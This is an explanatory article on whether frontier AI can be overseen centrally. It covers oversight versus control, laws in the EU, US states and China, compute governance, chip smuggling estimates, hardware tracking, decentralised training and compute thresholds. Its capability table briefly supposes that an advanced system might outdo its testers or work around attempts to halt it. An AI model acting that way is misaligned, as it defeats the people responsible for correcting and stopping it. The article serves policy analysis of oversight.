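# Can Advanced AI Be Overseen from a Centre?

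## What is centralised oversight of AI, and what does it have to do?

In centralised oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), one body has authority over many developers or users and can find, judge, watch and stop their AI systems. The body may be a government agency, an international organisation or, on a smaller scale, a company that supervises everything its staff and customers do with its models. Many proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, assume that such a body could do the job if governments gave it the powers. Whether it could depends partly on politics and partly on four technical factors: how capable the systems are, how hard they are to understand, how widely people use them, and how many people can train or download one.

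Catastrophists hold that no overseer can control a sufficiently advanced AI once it exists. Control optimists hold that humans can keep advanced AI under their control by achievable means, with or without a central overseer. People who hold these positions may not use these labels.

### From training to agents

The kind of AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, inside a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. The developer then uses specialised chips to train the model on enormous quantities of text. The model predicts what comes next at each point in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model can write prose and code. Further training rewards good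 answers and finished tasks, which makes the model useful and shapes how it behaves.

Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. An overseer can look for these physical signs and measure compute, the computing power that goes into a model. The finished model's behaviour is much harder to assess, because nobody wrote it line by line. The developer sets up the training that produces the model's weights, then has to test the model to find out what it will do in a new situation. This is the source of opacity, the difficulty of telling from a model's internals or outputs what it can do and why it acts as it does.

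Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, which engineers call inference, or change it with more training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so the company can log or refuse each request and cut customers off. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where the developer has none of these controls.

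An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools. In practice, a model runs in a loop. It receives a goal, opens a web page or runs a command, takes in the result and picks the next step, and it may go on like this for hours without anyone approving each action. An overseer therefore has to follow both what the model writes and what it does to other people's computers, accounts and files.

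### How central is central?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single institution, in this case a global one, houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. On this spectrum, trade is near the centralised end, because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization. Environmental policy is near the other end, with hundreds of treaties, some of which overlap, and no body that can settle conflicts between them. The paper leaves open what an AI centre would govern, which might be only high-risk applications, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or the underlying hardware.

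A body that only coordinates or only writes rules does not provide central oversight, because it does not oversee anyone. The centre also need not be global.

A company is the centre for its own systems. It knows what it is training, holds the weights, can read the logs and can switch the service off. No one is better placed to oversee those systems, but the company also has the strongest commercial reasons to ignore problems. A state can be the centre for the companies in its territory. It can enforce its rules through courts and police, but it mostly sees what the companies show it and has less authority beyond its borders. An international body would be a centre over states, and would rely on them for its information and most of its enforcement. Centres with wider reach therefore tend to know less about the systems themselves, and much of the debate about central oversight is over whether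 anything can make up for that.

The same arrangement can look centralised at one level and scattered at another. If six companies each strictly oversee their own AI, oversight is centralised within each company but divided among the six. A government that relies only on what the companies tell it does not count as another centre of oversight.

### Find, judge, watch, stop

Finding a system means knowing that it exists, who is training it and where copies of it run. Judging it means working out what it can do and whether it is likely to do harm, preferably before release. Watching it means following how it is used, including what people ask of it and what its agents do. Stopping covers halting a training run, blocking a release, cutting off a user and shutting down a model that is already running.

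The tasks depend on each other. An overseer cannot judge a model it has not found, and an order to stop is of little use if nobody can say which system it applies to. But an overseer can succeed at one task and still fail at another. A register of every large training run, for example, would help it find models but would not show which of them were dangerous.

Policy documents often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and level. Control takes place before or during operation and is part of running the system, as with a hard limit in the software or a person who must approve an action before it goes ahead. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or comes after the event, as with audits, accident reports, legal liability and appeals. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight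 more often detects them, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to do better next time. They build partly on work about company boards, in which control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is monitoring what other people do without doing it oneself.

Oversight that aims to prevent harm, they argue, always depends on control. Their example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its faults. Finding faults changes nothing until someone retrains or restricts the model. On this account, finding, judging and watching are forms of oversight, and stopping a system is an act of control. A ministry seldom controls a system directly. It orders a company to stop the system, so the order is only as effective as the company's control. If the company has lost control of the system, or gave it up by publishing the weights, no one who receives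 the order can fully carry it out.

The distinction between the two is not always sharp. A factory line with an inspector at the end can be described as a machine under outside oversight, or as one larger system that includes a human. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided that managers state clearly what the supervision is for and how it works.

Manheim and Homewood are stricter about understanding, and require an overseer to know a system well enough to recognise a failure. A second reviewer can catch what a tired colleague missed, but adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands what a given kind of failure looks like. Speed also limits oversight. A car's fuel injector works far too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix its limits in advance. They can do this because they know the device thoroughly and it meets a narrow range of situations. Neither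 is true of a general-purpose AI agent. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that robust control of frontier systems will ever be possible.

The four technical factors press on the four tasks unevenly.

| Factor | Tasks it threatens most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Judge, stop | A system may outdo the people who test it, or work around attempts to halt it |
| Opacity | Judge, watch | Neither weights nor outputs reliably show what a model can do or why it acts |
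| Deployment scale | Watch | The volume of use is more than human reviewers can read |
| Distributed access | Find, stop | Training runs and copies may sit where the overseer cannot see or reach them |

The pairings are rough, and the factors compound. A very capable model that anyone can download is harder to oversee than a model with only one of those properties.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

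No international body has authority over states' AI programmes. Cihon and colleagues found in 2020 that various United Nations agencies had begun work on AI, but that many lacked any effective means of enforcement. The oversight that exists comes from states, the European Union and AI companies.

The European Union comes closest to covering all four tasks. Its AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under it. Developers must notify the Commission when the compute used to train a model crosses a legal threshold. They must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, impose fines and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Its coverage of the four tasks is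 still limited. The Commission relies on developers' own notifications to find models and largely on incident reports to watch them, and an order to withdraw a model from Europe does not remove its weights from servers in places such as California or Hangzhou.

China's rules are also binding, and they apply to services more than to models. A company whose public generative AI service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must also act against illegal content, and the regulator can order it to suspend the service. This gives the state a role in every oversight task for public products. The generative AI rules do not apply to in-house research, where a new frontier model spends its first months.

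The UK's AI Security Institute has its own technical staff and tests models by agreement with the developers. It can only judge the models, because no law obliges a company to hand one over or to act on the results.

In the United States, the binding rules specific to frontier models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to a state office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws help the states watch developers after the fact, but they leave companies to judge the risks themselves, provided they disclose some of their reasoning. Neither law gives the state a general power to block a release.

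The federal government has preferred voluntary schemes. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme therefore judges models for only one kind of danger, and only if their developers agree. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short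 to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes.

It is hard to tell how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. One of his questions is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter a good deal to the British institute. The Congressional Research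 Service also mentions in passing that the administration required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Washington has therefore used a power to stop at least once, outside the order's voluntary procedure.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which is included through its AI business, xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company must run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.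 A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board review, which they "will aim" to hold by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

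None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports that Trump justified the self-policing by saying the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them. This argument has some merit, since a company's own engineers do know its models best. But the engineers also struggle with the models' opacity, and an auditor who confirms that a company's controls are running as designed has not judged the model itself.

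Of the four tasks, the accord covers judging and watching, and it assigns both to the companies. It has the companies fix the problems they identify, but gives no one outside them the power to stop a system. It does nothing to find developers who have not signed, including every developer in China.

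## Can an overseer find out who is training powerful AI?

An overseer looking for a developer who has not come forward can learn little from training data, algorithms or finished weights, because they are information that people can copy without leaving much of a trace. Chips are easier to trace because somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power them. Most plans for finding powerful AI systems rely on compute governance, the practice of overseeing AI through this hardware.

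Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case that later work builds on. They give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. A large training run is detectable, because it needs a big data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep them from a particular buyer, which is very hard to do with an algorithm once it is public. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating several of its key steps. And compute is quantifiable. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a frontier data centre can put about 3 × 10^20 useful operations per second into training, so a run of 100 days there would come to roughly 2.6 × 10^27 operations. (Epoch AI is a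 research group that collects data on AI development.)

Sastry's co-authors come from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, and they differ widely over which policies, if any, they want. They agree that compute alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is. A small specialised model, such as one built for military use, can be dangerous without using much compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They would exempt small-scale computing from oversight, because monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets and gives power to whoever does it.

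Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the name "Big Compute" to the assumption behind all this, which is that the most capable models are few, expensive and trained on large clusters of chips that a regulator can track. Kembery accepts that this describes the frontier well, but worries about what follows behind it, as models shrink, developers build on models that others have published, and training moves out of the big data centres.

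### From the factory to the data centre

An advanced chip begins with a lithography machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls already restrict where it can sell them. Very few factories can use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make the industry's "sub-14-nanometre" class of chips in 2023. TSMC of Taiwan dominated the most advanced class, and Samsung and Intel were the only other manufacturers. Satellite images and electricity figures can show whether someone is building a plant or has shut one down. An overseer can see almost every chip at this stage, but not what anyone will do with it.

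The finished chips go to a seller such as Nvidia, which reports its revenue to investors. From these accounts and other disclosures, outsiders can estimate how much computing power is reaching the market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing power sold per quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, with the combined power of two million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of measurement.)

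Chips are harder to trace after their first sale. Nvidia may sell them to a company that builds them into servers and resells the servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip sellers record revenue when they deliver to that first customer, so their accounts do not show where the chips end up. Customs records provide some of the missing information. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them, along with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

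A data centre large enough for frontier training is conspicuous because it needs a large power supply and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. It is harder to tell what the data centre is being used for. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for finding training runs this way.

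Concentrated ownership of AI chips helps an overseer. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that could get reliable answers from them would know a great deal. But the owner of a chip is often not the one training on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so an overseer who has located a data centre still has to find out who is using it.

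Cloud companies know who is training powerful AI on their machines because they bill customers for the use. Their records show how many chips each customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, and Ansari rates this monitoring as ready to use now. However, each company's records cover only its own machines, so they omit developers that own their chips. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is workable, although nobody had tested how accurate it would be if a customer or company had reason to mislead. In the European Union, the United States and Britain, no regulator yet has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

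Outsiders know less about computing clusters in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on them as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters. Even so, Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An overseer can infer from such an estimate what a site could train, but not what it is training.

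### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes China a good test of how excludable chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true number is near the top of that range, most of China's AI compute at the time was smuggled.

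Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up cases outside China in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for smuggling that nobody noticed, and got a median of 530,000. The second estimate uses reporting on the grey market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, allowed for sales that bypass them, and got about 700,000.

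The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but the evidence for both probably includes some of the same chips. The first estimate also depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Earlier estimates were lower but just as uncertain. CNAS (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers thought the data patchy and probably unreliable. Trade statistics also show a discrepancy, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded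 only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but statistics of this kind can't prove it.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it can be to establish where chips are, even under scrutiny. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports up to 2025. The shipments contained at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but says the number actually diverted could be zero.

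In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that in early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate that the company had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia, although it had blacklisted Megaspeed over suspicious activity. On 8 December, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired with other businessmen to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). No court has yet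 tested these allegations, but if they are true, Nvidia inspected its customer's data centres and still could not tell where its chips had gone.

How much this matters for finding powerful AI depends on whether the chips end up in one place. The equivalent of 660,000 H100s is about what xAI had at the time, so together they could train a frontier model. But much of the evidence from the grey market concerns smaller deals. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips scattered in such lots are difficult to trace, but they are of limited use for a single huge run. A buyer who gathered enough of them for frontier training would need a large data centre, with the visible signs of one.

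Even a complete list of the chips in China would not show who was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot learn how China uses its compute without something like banks' "know your customer" checks. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. US rules generally permit this, and the smuggling estimates leave it out.

### Building oversight into the hardware

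If chips can't be tracked through paperwork, engineers might be able to make the chips themselves traceable. Ansari examined 20 ways of using hardware to oversee AI, some already in use and others barely more than ideas. They fall into three classes: monitoring what people do with compute, verifying what they say about it, and enforcing rules on them. Ansari gave each mechanism one of four feasibility ratings, and split the rating where one version of a mechanism is further along than another. The table shows most of the mechanisms.

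| Ansari's rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classifiers in cooperative clouds; power readings; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud customers; export controls; mandatory reporting of large runs |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registry | Signed reports from security features on existing chips | Limits on cluster size; controls on chip production |
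| Needs research and development | Metering on the chip | Proof of training | Off-switches; remote disabling |
| Speculative | None | Several parties jointly authorising a run by cryptography | Networking limits built into chips |

Workload classifiers are among the most useful tools available today. They infer whether a customer is training an AI model from signs such as power draw, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. They have reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs in clouds where nobody was trying to disguise their work. Ansari found no systematic tests of how accurate they are when customers try to evade detection.

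A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose that a cloud company has 10,000 jobs running, that 100 of them are AI training, and that the classifier is wrong about one job in 20 of either kind. It will correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. A flag therefore doesn't prove that a job is AI training, but the classifier is still a useful filter, since billing records would then show which of the 590 flagged jobs were large enough to matter.

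A location check would address smuggling directly. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Ansari rates the software version of the check as near-term.

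Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require something of this kind. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

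By mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three bills on chip security that might go into the annual defence act. Even if it passes, it might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that location signals are only one of about four options in the version a House committee approved in March, and that the Commerce Department would choose among them. Another option is "periodic" inspections. Rehman thinks these are far too weak, because nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. Rehman has no legal training and does not claim to have researched the bill deeply, but the quoted text supports both points.

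Location checks show where a chip is. To find out how much training it has done, an overseer would want a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts the operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against anyone determined to cheat. No working prototype of a purpose-built meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and that it would take another 4 years for enough metered chips to be in use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

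The second part of that estimate may be too long. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the chips sold in any one year will account for about 60% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year, so metered chips could provide more computing power than the old ones fairly soon. But millions of the old chips would still work.

Proof of training is a method for verifying a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during training, together with a record of the data. An inspector can then rerun the training between two snapshots and check that the result matches the later one. A match is good evidence that the developer trained the model in the way it reported. The method could confirm an honest declaration without anyone watching the whole run, but nobody has yet worked out a version that is both secure and efficient. Inspectors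 can also visit the data centre in person. This has no technical obstacles, but it takes a lot of staff, and they cannot be there all the time.

To enforce rules, cloud companies can already refuse customers, and often do. The most ambitious alternative is an off-switch in the chip. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each need an electronic licence that must be renewed regularly, and they stop the chip from working if the licence expires. Ansari describes this design as still at the research stage. The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones, because a country that imports such chips would give whoever issues the licences power over its infrastructure.

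Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between rival states would need most, including metering, proof of training and off-switches, are also the least mature. They could be breakable and still be good enough, provided that cheating would cost a company more than complying, and that cheating by a state would leave evidence inspectors could find. But somebody has to build them while the few companies that make advanced chips can still be required to include them. Ansari thinks this window is narrowing as China invests in its own chip industry.

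Epoch AI's figures suggest that it is closing slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A change in export policy could quickly alter that forecast.

### Training spread over many sites

Almost all of these methods work best when a training run takes place in one large data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe two ways this is changing and complain that policy debates often confuse them. In distributed training, one coordinator trains a model across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many parties contribute their own computers without a central coordinator.

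Large companies distribute their training because they are running out of places with enough electricity. The biggest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Spreading a run out like this makes little difference to an overseer, because each site would still draw more than 800 megawatts and a single company would be in charge.

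Decentralised training is the harder case, and until recently it was not feasible for large models. Developers usually speed up training by running several copies of the model at once. Each copy trains on its own share of the data, and the copies then combine their updates so that they are identical again. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips inside a data centre exchange these updates several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's v3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years if the copies synchronised in the usual way over a typical household connection.

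Low-communication methods let the copies train alone for longer. In the best-known one, DiLoCo, each copy trains for up to 500 rounds before it shares the sum of its changes with the others. This cuts data traffic by a factor of up to 500 and makes the model only slightly worse. Developers can cut traffic further by rounding the numbers they send or by sending only the most important ones.

However, more copies mean a greater loss of quality. Going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 copies, which nobody has tried, the run would need about six times the compute of an ordinary one to get the same result.

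Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have used such methods to train models with around 10 billion weights on machines in different continents, connected by ordinary internet. In Prime Intellect's run, INTELLECT-1, the machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. The runs were mainly meant to show that the approach works, and they did. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, and Kryś and colleagues leave open how much of that gap developers can close. In Epoch AI's comparison, though, INTELLECT-1 scores about as well as a much smaller model that took a similar amount of compute and came out around the same time, so spreading out the work seems to have reduced performance only modestly.

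Later stages of training may suit scattered computers better. When developers train a model by rewarding good answers, much of the work is generating answers, which separate machines can do without constant contact. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-2, this way, with more than 800 contributing machines. In one set of benchmark results, it did slightly worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues say the cause could be a general flaw in this kind of training. For INTELLECT-3, a larger run, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised set-up.

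At the start of 2026, Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion weights in the largest decentralised run known to be under way. Its network, Templar, achieved about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, some 300 times fewer than a frontier data centre. The largest decentralised runs to date had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4.

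The compute in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. On those trends the two would meet in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the decentralised trend can last that long. It compared decentralised training with two other networks of scattered computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run. The computers that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware would buy enough for about 3 × 10^27 operations, the scale of a frontier run at the end of 2025.

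Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current size. On current trends, they would have to grow more than ten-million-fold to catch up with the frontier, because frontier runs are growing too. Epoch AI therefore thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade, although it sees no technical barrier if they had the chips.

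Kryś and colleagues reach a similar view on economic grounds. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but does not reduce the number a model needs. The largest companies can adopt any method the start-ups invent, and can also afford chips with fast memory, which most volunteers cannot. The largest companies should therefore keep their lead, and export controls on chips should still matter.

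Some critics think this underestimates the problem. Ansari cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that nobody could govern it without total control over the world's computers. Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Kryś and colleagues warn that these methods could make it easier to avoid government oversight, and that customer checks and workload monitoring are not improving fast enough to prevent this.

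So far, decentralised projects have been easy to find because they advertise for volunteers and investors. The leading start-ups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Stopping a project would be harder, because a fully decentralised network would have no operator to receive the order, and if some machines dropped out, the rest could carry on. No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but several developers are aiming for this. Epoch AI concludes that rules enforced through large data centres will only reach models above a certain size, and that this size will rise as decentralised training grows.

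## Can a limit on training compute pick out the dangerous models?

An overseer who can see only the larger training runs misses little if the dangerous models are also the large ones. Several laws assume that dangerous models are large. Each sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has extra duties.

Lawmakers like compute mainly because a developer can calculate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. A company planning a training run has to reserve the chips, so it can multiply their number by their speed and by the length of the run. Compute is also a guide to how well a model will predict text. Researchers measure this by the model's loss, which is lower for better predictions and falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. A regulator who relies on a threshold must also assume that a model with a lower loss can do more and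 that a model that can do more is more dangerous, and neither assumption holds exactly.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. This triggers the Act's testing and reporting duties, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if it judges its capabilities equivalent.

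California's line is ten times higher, at 10^26. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). A California State Assembly analysis of the bill says that a developer that crosses only the compute line must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and issue a report on each model it releases. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

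Both thresholds are low for current hardware. Epoch AI gives a figure of 3 × 10^20 operations a second for a frontier data centre. At that rate, a developer would reach 10^25 operations in about nine hours and 10^26 in less than four days.

Politicians proposed several changes in 2026, but both numbers were still in force in early December. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A draft federal bill, which the investor David Sacks says Anthropic wrote, would set the threshold at 10^25. Sacks objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

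### Frontier models below the line

The best evidence against the Californian threshold comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. It adds that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further detail that many used "considerably less", and cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the count includes reinforcement learning.

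A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California's definition, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models had exceeded that threshold, and one probably has. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's wording allows for the possibility that the strongest Claude models used more. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier version of the company's top public model, needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and guesses that newer methods have made training about three times as efficient. If so, Anthropic could now train a model as good as Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, the level at which California's duties begin.

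Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Barnett (2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

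As methods improve, more capabilities can be reached with less compute than a fixed threshold. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. The compute required therefore falls tenfold every ln 10 / ln *g* years, which is about 15 months if methods improve sixfold a year.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 6 × 10^23 |
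|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 56 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 34 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 15 months |

The last column ends at the top of the range for the largest decentralised training runs up to early 2026. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, scattered volunteers who knew the methods could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models in under three years, with no more computing power than they had in early 2026.

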